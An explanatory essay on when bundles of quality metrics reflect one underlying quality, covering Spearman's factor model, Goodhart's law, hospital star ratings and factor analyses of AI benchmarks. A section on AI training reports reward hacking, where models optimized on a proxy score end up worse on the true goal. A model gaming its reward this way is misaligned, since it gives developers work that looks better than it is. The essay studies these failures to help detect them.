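# When many narrow quality metrics track one underlying excellence

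## What does it mean for many metrics to track one quality?

A metric is a narrow score for a person, a text, a computer model or a piece of research, such as a spelling mark, a benchmark result or a citation count. People rarely care much about the narrow thing itself. They collect several metrics into a bundle, often average the bundle into one number (a composite), and treat the result as a sign of the target quality, which is something broader that nobody can observe directly, such as how good a writer or a scientist is. Schools have judged pupils this way for over a century, and companies that build AI systems now use bundles of metrics to compare and train their models.

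A teacher grades a stack of essays on clarity, accuracy, originality, structure and evidence, hoping that the five marks together will reveal the target quality, which is how good each essay is as a whole. This hope has some basis, because such marks tend to rise and fall together. In *ICLE++* (2026), which covers 1,006 essays scored overall and on ten traits, all ten traits correlated positively with overall quality. The weakest correlation, for the clarity of the essay's thesis, was 0.497, on a scale where 1 means that two scores move in perfect step and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. When nearly all the metrics in a bundle also correlate positively with one another, statisticians call the pattern a positive manifold.

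### The one-factor model

The psychologist Charles Spearman found such a pattern in 1904 in schoolchildren's grades. Grades in mathematics, English and history all correlated, and Spearman proposed, as Shalizi (2016) recounts in *Factor Models*, that they did so because each of them correlated with one hidden variable. A variable that accounts for many correlations in this way is a common factor. For the essays, the model has one line per metric:

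metric *i* = loading *i* × target quality + error *i*

The loading is how strongly a metric responds to the target quality, and the error is everything else that moves the metric. For convenience, we can standardize the metrics and the target quality, rescaling each to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, without restricting the model. Shalizi stresses that the assumptions that can be false are that the errors don't correlate with the target quality or with each other.

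Under those assumptions, the correlation between two metrics is the product of their loadings. Suppose clarity has a loading of 0.8 on the target quality *q*, and structure has a loading of 0.7. Because the metrics are standardized, their correlation is the average, over all essays, of clarity times structure. That product is (0.8*q* + error₁)(0.7*q* + error₂), which expands to 0.56*q*² plus three terms that each contain an error. Those three terms average to zero because the errors are uncorrelated with *q* and with each other. The average of *q*² is the variance of *q*, which is 1, so the correlation is 0.56.

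With invented loadings for all five metrics, the model fixes the whole table of correlations:

| | Loading | Structure | Evidence | Accuracy | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Structure | 0.7 | | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Evidence | 0.6 | | | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy | 0.5 | | | | 0.20 |
| Originality | 0.4 | | | | |

Two fairly good metrics correlate at only 0.56, so a moderate correlation doesn't mean that either is bad. Accuracy and originality correlate at 0.20, which looks negligible, even though both depend on the same quality in this invented world.

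In practice, people see the correlations and have to work out the loadings from them. University of Toronto's *Confirmatory Factor Analysis* (2015) shows that three metrics are enough to do this. The square of clarity's loading equals its correlation with structure times its correlation with evidence, divided by the correlation between structure and evidence: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. The loading could be 0.8 or −0.8, since both fit the data equally well. A factor behind mathematics tests could likewise be named mathematical inability if every sign were reversed, so people have to choose the name themselves. A good fit also doesn't prove that a single quality is at work, because other causes can produce the same correlations.

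### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose the teacher overlooks a footnote and marks one essay too low on evidence. This metric-specific error doesn't affect the other four marks, so it lowers the average only slightly. It would lower an average of twenty marks even less.

Now suppose the teacher favors long essays, so padding raises all five marks a little. This is a shared error, meaning that many metrics are wrong in the same direction on the same essay, and averaging the marks doesn't reduce it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes how a panel of evaluators who share a bias grows more confident but stays almost as biased as one member.

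Shared error also makes the metrics look like better measures of quality than they are. Suppose the clarity and structure marks each respond to padding with a weight of 0.3, and padding is unrelated to quality. Their correlation rises from 0.56 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the whole increase comes from padding.

Human graders are prone to the halo effect, where a good overall impression raises every separate mark. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) suggests that this partly explains an odd result in the grading of second-language writing. Language models' overall scores correlated strongly with the reference marks for single aspects such as logicality, in some cases more strongly than the models' scores for the aspect itself. Part of the correlation may be real, since people who write well in one respect often write well in others.

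AI graders share errors too. A judge is a language model that grades outputs, usually those of other models. It may pick the better of two answers or grade one answer against a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. In about half of the 51, the judges saw contradictions that weren't there. Changing the type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between ordinary language models and decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Possible causes include overly literal reading, similar training and a reluctance to award top marks, but the data were not enough to distinguish them.

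Correlations don't detect an error that shifts every score by the same amount. If a grader takes half a point off every essay, the order of the essays and every correlation stay the same. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that language models tend to mark grammar and conventions more harshly than human raters do, and correlations would miss this if the harshness were the same for every essay.

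### Goodhart's law

So far we have assumed that nobody is trying to score high on the metrics. The classic warning about what happens when somebody does comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks looked for monetary quantities with a stable relationship to inflation and made them targets, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, concluded in *Problems of monetary management* (1975) that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). One reason, as McIntyre (2000) notes, is that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets, which the old statistic does not cover.

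The best-known version is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, credit it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about audits of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997). Taken literally, it is too strong, and Goodhart's "will tend to" is safer, because plenty of measures stay useful for years after they become targets.

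In *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, Kobrin, Deng and Shaw (2007), researchers at the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test in the United States, examined 2,820 SAT essays. They found a correlation of 0.62 between the number of words and the scores that human readers gave. They reasonably argued that it takes a certain length to develop a point of view, and noted that an essay of 220 words still earned 11 points out of 12. Length is therefore a fair sign of a good essay among students who write until they have made their case.

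Once students hear about the correlation, some of them will pad. Suppose each of the five metrics has a weight of 0.7 on quality and 0.3 on padding, with metric-specific error making up the rest of its variance. At first, padding is unrelated to quality, any two metrics correlate at 0.58, and the average of all five correlates with quality at 0.86. Then some students start padding more, which triples the spread of padding and changes nothing else. The correlation between any two metrics rises to 0.76, but the correlation of the average with quality falls to 0.60. Anyone who judges the metrics by how well they agree will wrongly conclude that they have improved.

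This is why agreement under observation and agreement under optimization need separate tests. Early data from essays by people who weren't writing for the marks contain little information about whether the metrics will still agree once people are. The outcome also depends on how students respond to the pressure to score well. If every student pads equally, the ranking stays the same and the average mark rises without the essays getting better. If padding takes time from other work in the 25 minutes that the SAT allowed for the essay, the essays get worse while their scores go up.

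Thomas and Uminsky describe essay-grading programs that relied mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling, and that gave good scores to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. In a study of the grading program e-rater, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) note that the program added up weighted features, whereas human raters seemed to apply rules and conditions. This difference may help explain such failures, because long words can make up for a lack of meaning in a weighted sum, but a human rater can refuse to pass an essay that makes no sense.

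Graders no longer all favor longer answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that padding an answer helped it with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo but hurt it with five judges from 2026, even when the padded answer was the better one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the bias from a fixed string of padding was 0.547 for a small judge and about 0.13 for a much stronger one. However, rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone still swayed the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested, and it tended to sway different judges on the same items. Writers who want to exploit a panel of such judges would therefore need a trick other than padding, but a single trick might well work on the whole panel.

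### How AI developers push on a metric

AI developers apply optimization pressure deliberately, and on a far larger scale than students who game their marks on the side. They often begin with a reward model, typically a language model that outputs a single score for an answer instead of text. They train it on pairs of answers in which people have picked the one they prefer, so that it can predict such preferences for new answers.

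The simplest way to use the score is best-of-*n* selection. The language model writes *n* answers to the same question, the reward model or judge scores them all, and the developer keeps the top one. This doesn't change the language model. A larger *n* puts more selection pressure on the score.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer receives a score (the reward), and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the reward comes from people's preferences, developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback. They usually subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting too far from the starting model, because without it the model can end up writing nonsense that scores well.

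To find out whether any of this improved the answers, researchers need a stand-in for true quality. They use a "gold" evaluator, such as a panel of experts or a much larger reward model, and treat its scores as the truth during an experiment. It plays no part in selection or training. It also makes errors, and an experiment can only show what its gold evaluator can detect. If the rewarded score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the model is being overoptimized. A cheaper check is a held-out metric, which measures the same target quality but wasn't used for selection or training.

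*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that distinguishes observing a proxy from optimizing it. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward under the ordinary behaviour of some base model, before optimization. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was for the base model. The first condition excludes cases where a bad outcome is expected, such as rewarding the exact opposite of what one wants. In the paper's traffic simulator, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving, so speed is a sensible proxy. After reinforcement learning on speed, the correlation broke down and commutes got worse than before. The same thing happened in simulations of pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and with a language model.

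Repairing a known flaw in a metric doesn't necessarily close the gap between the metric and the quality it tracks. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward that subtracted points for length. The model's answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. The same training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that has moved the problem elsewhere. Distinguishing them requires looking at the answers the model gives after training on the repaired reward.

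A teacher who wants to rely on the five marks therefore needs to find out whether they all reflect one quality, and whether working to raise the marks also improves that quality.

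## Do correlated metrics show that one quality lies behind them?

Spearman argued that they can, provided that the correlations form a particular pattern. Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), measured how small a difference in pitch the boys at an English preparatory school could hear. He compared the results with the boys' standing in four school subjects and with a ranking of their musical ability. All the correlations were positive:

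| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

The correlations get smaller almost everywhere as one reads right or down the table. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy. It would be surprising if each activity needed its own separate ability, because musical talent should then go mainly with a good ear for pitch. But music correlated at only 0.40 with pitch and at 0.63 with classics. Spearman concluded that all these activities depend, to different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in parentheses matter because a group of functions can produce the same pattern as a single one.

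Spearman also tried to remove the effect of measurement error. At a village school he had several ratings of 24 children's intelligence, along with tests of how well the children could distinguish sounds, shades and weights. The ratings correlated with the sensory tests at 0.38 on average. But noisy metrics correlate weakly with everything, including each other. The ratings correlated among themselves at 0.55 and the sensory tests at 0.25, so Spearman divided 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25) and got about 1. He concluded that what the ratings had in common was identical to what the sensory tests had in common. To check the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target, and the formula correctly gave 1.00. But the shooters' errors were independent, and the formula gives the wrong answer if people who rate a child's intelligence share an error. A sample of 24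 children is also too small for a precise answer.

### The tetrad test

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, describes the numerical test that Spearman came to use for the hierarchy. It takes four metrics at a time. If a single factor explains the correlations, each correlation is the product of two loadings. Multiplying *r*₁₂ by *r*₃₄ then gives the product of all four loadings, and so does multiplying *r*₁₃ by *r*₂₄:

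*r*₁₂ · *r*₃₄ = *r*₁₃ · *r*₂₄

The difference between the two sides is called a tetrad difference, or tetrad, and under the one-factor model it is zero apart from sampling error. In the invented table of essay marks, clarity and structure correlate at 0.56, and evidence and accuracy at 0.30, so the product is 0.168. The correlations for clarity with evidence (0.48) and structure with accuracy (0.35) also multiply to 0.168, so the tetrad is zero. In Spearman's data, the three ways of pairing the four school subjects give products of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. With at most 33 boys, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

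The test can detect a shared error that affects only some of the metrics. If padding raises the correlation between clarity and structure from 0.56 to 0.65 and leaves the others unchanged, the first product becomes 0.195 and no longer matches the other two, which stay at 0.168. But if padding affects all four marks with a weight of 0.3, it adds 0.09 to every correlation, and the three products become 0.254, 0.251 and 0.250. No realistic sample of essays would distinguish these from a perfect fit, so the marks of a teacher who grades everything partly on length would pass the test.

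### Thomson's many small abilities

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson challenged Spearman's conclusion from 1916 onward, at first through experiments with dice. In the mature version of Thomson's model, the mind contains many small elements called bonds, such as pieces of knowledge, skills and habits of thought. Each test uses a random sample of bonds, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those bonds. The bonds are independent, so someone who is strong in one is no more likely to be strong in another.

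Suppose there are 10,000 bonds, each with a variance of 1. Test 1 uses 36% of them, or 3,600, and test 2 uses 49%, or 4,900. Because the samples are random, test 2 also uses about 49% of test 1's bonds, so the two tests share 1,764. The variance of a score is the number of bonds it sums over, and the covariance of two scores is the number of bonds they share. The correlation is therefore 1,764 / √(3,600 × 4,900) = 0.42. In general, tests that use shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the bonds correlate at √(*p*₁*p*₂). Adding two more tests gives this table:

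| | Share of bonds | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Test 2 | 0.49 | | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Test 3 | 0.64 | | | 0.72 |
| Test 4 | 0.81 | | | |

The products 0.42 × 0.72, 0.48 × 0.63 and 0.54 × 0.56 all equal 0.3024, so the tetrads vanish. A statistician who fitted Spearman's model would find loadings of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and a perfect fit, although the model that generated the correlations contains no general ability. This result depends on the bonds overlapping at random. If tests 1 and 2 both involved words and shared 2,500 bonds, they would correlate at 0.60 and the tetrads would no longer all vanish.

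Tredoux objects that Thomson's model still contains a general ability. Any bond can contribute to any test, so Tredoux calls the pool of bonds a "conjectured reservoir of general intelligence sliced and diced". The arithmetic partly supports this. A person's total over all 10,000 bonds correlates with test 1 at exactly 0.6 and with test 2 at exactly 0.7, and among people with the same total, the tests are uncorrelated. The total therefore behaves like Spearman's factor in every table of correlations. But the total doesn't cause the test scores. If a teacher strengthens 100 bonds, the total rises as a result, and scores rise only on tests that use those bonds.

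Spearman complained that the model didn't allow for differences between people, presumably because strengths and weaknesses in thousands of independent bonds would largely average out. Thomson answered that some people might have better bonds than others overall. He conceded a lot with this answer, since an advantage across all of someone's bonds is hard to distinguish from a general ability.

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived Thomson's model, and *Measuring mental capacity* later compared an updated version with Spearman's. The two are statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply very different things about how the brain works. More test scores of the same kind therefore can't show which is right, whether they come from schoolchildren or from the AI models in which researchers have since found a general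 factor.

### Abilities that help each other, and abilities that get in the way

In Thomson's model, tests correlate because they use some of the same elements. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) showed that tests can correlate even without shared elements. In this account, called mutualism, separate abilities help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading more teaches the child more words.

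Each ability in the model has its own limit, which differs from person to person, and grows until it reaches that limit plus whatever help it gets from the others. Take two abilities, *x*₁ and *x*₂, with unrelated limits *K*₁ and *K*₂ that vary equally among people. If each ability adds 0.3 of its own level to the other, growth stops when

*x*₁ = *K*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + 0.3*x*₁

Solving these gives *x*₁ = (*K*₁ + 0.3*K*₂) / 0.91, and *x*₂ is the same with the limits swapped. Each ability depends partly on the other's limit, so the two correlate at 0.6 / 1.09 = 0.55. If four abilities help each other equally, all the correlations are the same and the tetrads vanish again. The general factor appears as the child grows up, although the abilities share nothing at birth.

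Mutualism predicts that, among children who reason equally well at age seven, those with larger vocabularies should tend to improve faster at reasoning afterward. A single table of correlations can't test this, because researchers need to follow the same children for years.

Kovacs and Conway (2019) propose process overlap theory, a more specific version of Thomson's model. It holds that every test needs some processes specific to its field, such as rotating shapes or knowing words, and some general ones, such as keeping an intermediate result in mind while working on the next step. The general processes come up in far more tests, so tests from different fields correlate. Burgoyne (2022) explains that similar tests cluster together because they also share the processes specific to their field. Kovacs and Conway also used a version of the theory to simulate test scores with no single ability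 behind them, and a model with a general factor still fitted those scores.

Unlike in Thomson's account, a strength in one process can't always make up for a weakness in another. Someone who keeps losing track of intermediate results will fail a geometry problem however good they are at picturing shapes. General processes can therefore limit performance, and a person who is very weak in one will do badly on nearly every test. Other people's scores depend more on specialized processes, so among them the tests should correlate less.

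Mental tests tend to correlate less strongly among people of higher ability. Spearman described this pattern in the 1920s and called it a law of diminishing returns. Detterman and Daniel (1989) found the strongest correlations among people with low IQs, and a meta-analysis by Blum and Holling (2017) also found this pattern on average. Individual studies vary a lot, partly because it is hard to compare correlations across ability levels. A test that is too easy for the ablest people can't separate them, which lowers its correlations even if the underlying abilities are just as closely related. Selecting a narrow range of ability also lowers correlations. In the one-factor model, for example, the marks given to essays of exactly equal quality would not correlate. Still, anyone who uses a bundle of metrics to choose among the best candidates should expect the metrics to agree less than they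 do in the whole population.

### Halo

All the explanations so far place the cause of the correlations in the person tested. When people assign the scores, the cause may instead be the rater's halo effect, which can make all the scores correlate positively even when the traits are unrelated.

Researchers can estimate this halo effect by comparing ratings within and across raters. If marks for skill and teamwork correlate more strongly when one manager gives both than when two managers give one each, the excess comes from the individual rater. *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?* (Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones, 2005) combined 90 years of studies of workplace ratings and found that halo inflated the correlations between aspects of performance by 33% when supervisors gave the ratings and by 63% when colleagues did. A true correlation of 0.45 would thus appear as 0.60 in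 supervisors' ratings and 0.73 in colleagues' ratings.

After Viswesvaran and colleagues corrected for halo and three other kinds of measurement error, a general factor still explained 60% of the variance. That figure describes performance as it would look without measurement error. The share is much smaller in actual ratings, so the figure is of little use in judging how far to trust them. Viswesvaran and Ones, in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, agree that one rater's halo can't fully explain the general factor, but note that researchers have no consensus on what the factor is. It could be conscientiousness or intelligence. Some of it could also be halo that several raters share, for example because they have all heard that someone is a star, and comparing raters with each other can't remove that shared impression.

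### Metrics that make up a quality

Correlations are irrelevant when the metrics make up a quality instead of being caused by it. Such metrics are called formative. Metrics are reflective if the quality causes the scores, as a fever causes a high reading on a thermometer. Socioeconomic status is the standard example of a quality with formative metrics. Income, education and occupation make up a person's status, so a raise in itself increases their status. It would be odd to think that a hidden status causes all three.

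Bollen and Lennox (1991), in *Conventional Wisdom on Measurement*, explained why the usual advice for building tests fails for formative metrics. Reflective metrics of one quality should correlate, and a test designer can drop one of several good ones without changing what the test measures. Formative metrics can correlate positively, negatively or not at all, and dropping one changes the meaning of the composite, as when income is removed from a measure of status. A designer who drops metrics that don't correlate with the rest may therefore remove an essential part of the quality.

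Correlations can't show which kind of metric one has. Kovacs and Conway regard IQ as formative, an index that summarizes many abilities, even though its parts correlate strongly. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this standard, a formative index measures nothing beyond its components. It can still be useful, as a cost-of-living index is, even though no underlying "cost of living" causes the prices of bread and rent.

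The distinction also matters once people try to raise their scores. Changing a reflective metric directly doesn't change the quality behind it, just as cooling a thermometer doesn't cure a fever. Raising someone's income does raise their status, because income is part of status. The risks with a formative metric like this are that the income figure may be false or that people may neglect components the index leaves out. A bundle can contain both kinds. If a teacher thinks that good evidence is part of what makes an essay good, the evidence mark is a reflective metric of the essay's evidence, which is itself a formative part of the essay's quality.

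### The US hospital star ratings

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US government agency that runs public health insurance for older Americans, gives each hospital between one and five stars. When the ratings began in 2016, CMS sorted dozens of measures into seven groups, such as mortality, safety and patient experience. For each group, it fitted a latent variable model, a one-factor model of the kind Spearman used, and took the estimated factor as the hospital's score for the group. It then averaged the seven scores using weights it had chosen itself.

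The model is attractive because nobody at CMS had to decide how much weight to give each measure within a group. CMS's *Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Period* (2017) explains that measures had more influence on the score if they correlated more with the others in their group. But a measure can matter a lot to patients without correlating with the other measures. In July 2016, the loading for infections with *C. difficile*, a dangerous gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals, was −0.007, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A hospital could have prevented many of these infections without noticeably improving its safety score.

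In *Efficient Frontier Approach to Scoring and Ranking Hospital Performance*, Adelman (2020) examined the premise that a single factor drives quality in each group of measures. Adelman showed that when measures correlate weakly or not at all, a model based on this premise can effectively ignore some of them, and small changes in the data can move nearly all the weight from one measure to another.

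As a simplified example, suppose a group has eight measures. One of them correlates with each of the other seven at 0.1, and those seven correlate with each other at 0.01. By the formula for three metrics, the square of the first measure's loading is 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 1, so the "hidden quality" is just the first measure, which gets all the weight. If the correlations among the other seven rise to 0.02, a change that could be pure noise, the squared loading falls to 0.5 and the first measure's share of the weight falls from 100% to about 58%.

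Until 2018, the safety score in CMS's hospital star ratings depended mostly on PSI-90, a composite of complications and accidents such as falls. In the data for July 2018, it depended mostly on complications from hip and knee replacements, although these operations affect far fewer patients. Chicago Booth's *A Problem with Hospital Ratings* reports that Rush University Medical Center in Chicago had improved in many areas, yet its preview rating fell from five stars to three. Rush calculated that a single measure made up about 98% of the safety score, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Hospital says CMS star rating system has been wrong for two years*. After hospitals protested, CMS delayed publication and modified the ratings so that PSI-90 dominated again, and Rush got four stars. Adelman compared the system to a teacher who announces the weights for quizzes and papers at the end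 of the semester, after seeing how the students did.

In September 2019 CMS invited hospitals, patients and measurement experts to discuss the method. CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings Listening Session Meeting Summary Report* (2019) says one administrator doubted that the safety measures still reflected a single latent variable after a change in how hospitals code diagnoses. Another defended the model, arguing that hospitals couldn't easily game it by concentrating on the measures with the most weight. This is true, but because the weights were unpredictable, hospitals also couldn't tell which honest improvements would count.

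CMS replaced the model with a simple average from 2021. CMS's *CY 2021 Medicare Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System and Ambulatory Surgical Center* (2020) gives practical reasons for the change: an average is simpler and lets hospitals better predict their ratings. The average doesn't need the one-factor assumption, though CMS didn't announce that the assumption was false. According to an overview by Telligen (2024), a health-care company, the average was still in use in December 2024, with four groups of measures weighted at 22% each and timely and effective care at 12%.

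Those weights are judgments about what matters, and they affect the ranking because the measures agree so little. Pollock, Ubl and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings With Random Measure Weights*, studied 2,700 hospitals and 45 measures. No hospital was in the top tenth on more than 20 measures, and the median hospital was in the top tenth on three. They then drew 100,000 random sets of weights. Under at least one set, 47.7% of the hospitals reached the top tenth overall, but only 9% did so under at least half of the sets.

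Reaching the top tenth once in 100,000 attempts is easy. The ratings aren't arbitrary, though, since under random weights five-star hospitals landed at the 89th percentile on average and one-star hospitals at about the 10th. If the 45 measures were independent, the best of 2,700 hospitals would be in the top tenth on only about 13 of them. The actual figure of 20 suggests that the measures have something in common. Some of what they share may be trivial, since several come from the same patient survey.

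### Evidence beyond correlation

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits with several methods and comparing the correlations. Metrics of the same trait should agree even when the methods differ (convergent validity), and they should agree more with each other than with metrics of other traits (discriminant validity).

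Suppose two graders mark the same essays and produce these correlations:

| | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Clarity (grader A) with clarity (grader B) | 0.60 |
| Clarity (grader A) with evidence (grader B) | 0.40 |
| Clarity (grader A) with evidence (grader A) | 0.65 |

The graders agree fairly well on clarity, and 0.60 is higher than 0.40, so they distinguish clarity from evidence to some extent. But grader A's two marks correlate more strongly than the two graders' clarity marks do, which points to a strong halo. The 0.40 is the starting point for judging whether one quality lies behind both marks, since one grader's halo can't explain it. By the same reasoning, Spearman's correlation of 0.66 between classics and pitch is better evidence for a common cause than his 0.83 between classics and French, because a hearing test and a school examination have little method in common.

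A bundle should also have measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of the target quality get the same scores on average, whichever group they belong to. If graders take half a point off second-language writers' grammar marks for harmless oddities of phrasing, the correlations within each group don't change, but the composite ranks these writers too low. Statisticians check for this by fitting the factor model in each group and testing whether the loadings and the average score at a given level of the factor are the same across groups.

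Running the same check before and after a metric becomes a target can miss gaming. In the earlier example, some students start padding more, which triples the spread of padding. All five marks combine quality and padding in the same proportion, so the statistical model can't separate the two. It yields a single factor with the same loadings both times. The students differ more on that factor afterward, but quality's share of its variance has fallen from 84% to 38%.

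Changing one quality while holding the others fixed can show whether a rater's opinion of one affects their ratings of the others. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed students one of two videotaped interviews with the same lecturer, who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version also rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent more favorably, although these were the same in both. A teacher can run a similar test by adding better evidence to an essay, leaving the rest unchanged, and having different colleagues grade the two versions. If the version with better evidence also gets higher marks for clarity, at least part of the correlation between the marks comes from the graders.

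Researchers can also intervene on the writers, for example by giving a random half of them an extra week to revise. If the extra week improves a single quality, the average marks should rise in proportion to their loadings, so clarity, with a loading of 0.8, should gain twice as much as originality, with 0.4. If the students spend the week on padding that affects every mark with a weight of 0.3, all five marks should rise by the same amount. If they work only on their sources, the evidence mark may rise alone, even if it correlated strongly with the others before.

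## Do the scores of AI systems share a common factor?

Scores on capability tests largely share a common factor, while the evidence on safety is mixed. Researchers study this by treating AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) as the tests. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) summarizes two early results. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analyzed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed 591 models and found one strong factor that explained 66% of the variance.

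### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines 39 benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a model's index predicts its scores on the individual benchmarks very well, even though the benchmarks cover tasks as different as mathematics, programming and playing the video game Factorio.

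Epoch AI also used principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. This component captured about half of the variance, and the main benchmarks all had positive and fairly similar weights in it. That share is not directly comparable with Ilić and Gignac's 66%, because it depends on the number of tests. If every pair of *K* tests correlates at *r*, the first component explains *r* + (1 − *r*)/*K* of the variance. With *r* = 0.5, that is 75% for two tests, 60% for five and 51% for 39.

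The second component was only borderline significant. It had positive weights for tasks in which a model operates a computer or works through many steps, and negative weights for understanding video and for very hard mathematics. A colleague of the author recognized it as "Claude", the model family made by Anthropic. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Epoch AI filled in missing scores from models with similar results, which may have made the scores look more consistent than they are.

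### How many factors?

*IQ Test for LLMs* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. The factors include instruction following, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning. Tasks with the same format often depended on different factors. For example, scores on GPQA's science questions depended on the factor for graduate-level reasoning, while scores on TriviaQA's trivia questions depended on the factor for understanding long documents.

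Either eight factors or one can describe the same data. Maimon and colleagues required their factors to be uncorrelated, so anything that all 44 tasks share has to be spread over several factors. They also used Kaiser's rule, which keeps every component that explains more variance than a single task does. This rule keeps too many components when there are few models. With random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks, it would keep more than a dozen. The journal version, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2026), says in its abstract that "a small number of latent factors" captures most of the structure, but the abstract doesn't give the number.

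Parallel analysis is stricter than Kaiser's rule. It keeps a component only if it is larger than the corresponding component in random data of the same shape. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied both methods to six benchmarks, and only Kaiser's rule found a second factor.

### Release dates and model size

Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate in a sample that covers several years. Krakauer estimated how much this matters for 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The first component explained 90% of the variance before Krakauer removed each benchmark's trend over time, and 77% after. Most of the common factor therefore doesn't depend on release dates.

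Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened as developers have specialized. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released over the next six months. One or two unusual models could cause such a drop in samples this small. The drop could also have occurred because some of the benchmarks had become too easy for the newer models. Krakauer reports 64% for models released since September 2024, but from only four models and four benchmarks.

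The negative correlations that Krakauer interprets as trade-offs beneath the general factor are mostly a result of arithmetic. Removing the first component turned 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks negative. But the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in that component, so each model's leftover scores add up to about zero, which forces the correlations between benchmarks to average about −0.25. The actual average was −0.24. Two positive correlations are more informative because they suggest two narrower abilities. Leftover scores in competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at +0.59, and those in school arithmetic and programming at +0.53.

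*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used a much larger sample of 4,395 open models and 19 tasks, such as keeping track of shuffled objects and detecting sarcasm. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.64 on average. Larger models did better on most tasks, and when Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

An ordinary factor analysis of these scores gave a dominant factor that explained 72% of the variance the tasks had in common. Model size accounted for almost half of the differences between models on this factor, and Kearns concluded that it was largely a stand-in for size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences the factors and the scores are adjusted for guessing and for leveling off near the top. This gave two large factors instead of one dominant factor, and they explained 41% and 36%.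 A version that adjusted the scores but left size out gave almost the same factors, so it seems that the adjustment broke up the dominant factor and that including size contributed little.

A link with size also doesn't make a factor spurious, because larger models really are better at many tasks, whereas padding raises an essay's marks without improving the essay. Someone choosing a model for general use has no reason to subtract the effect of size. Controlling for size is useful for finding out whether models of the same size still differ in general ability. The remaining correlation of 0.48 suggests that they do, although differences in training data or release date could explain part of it.

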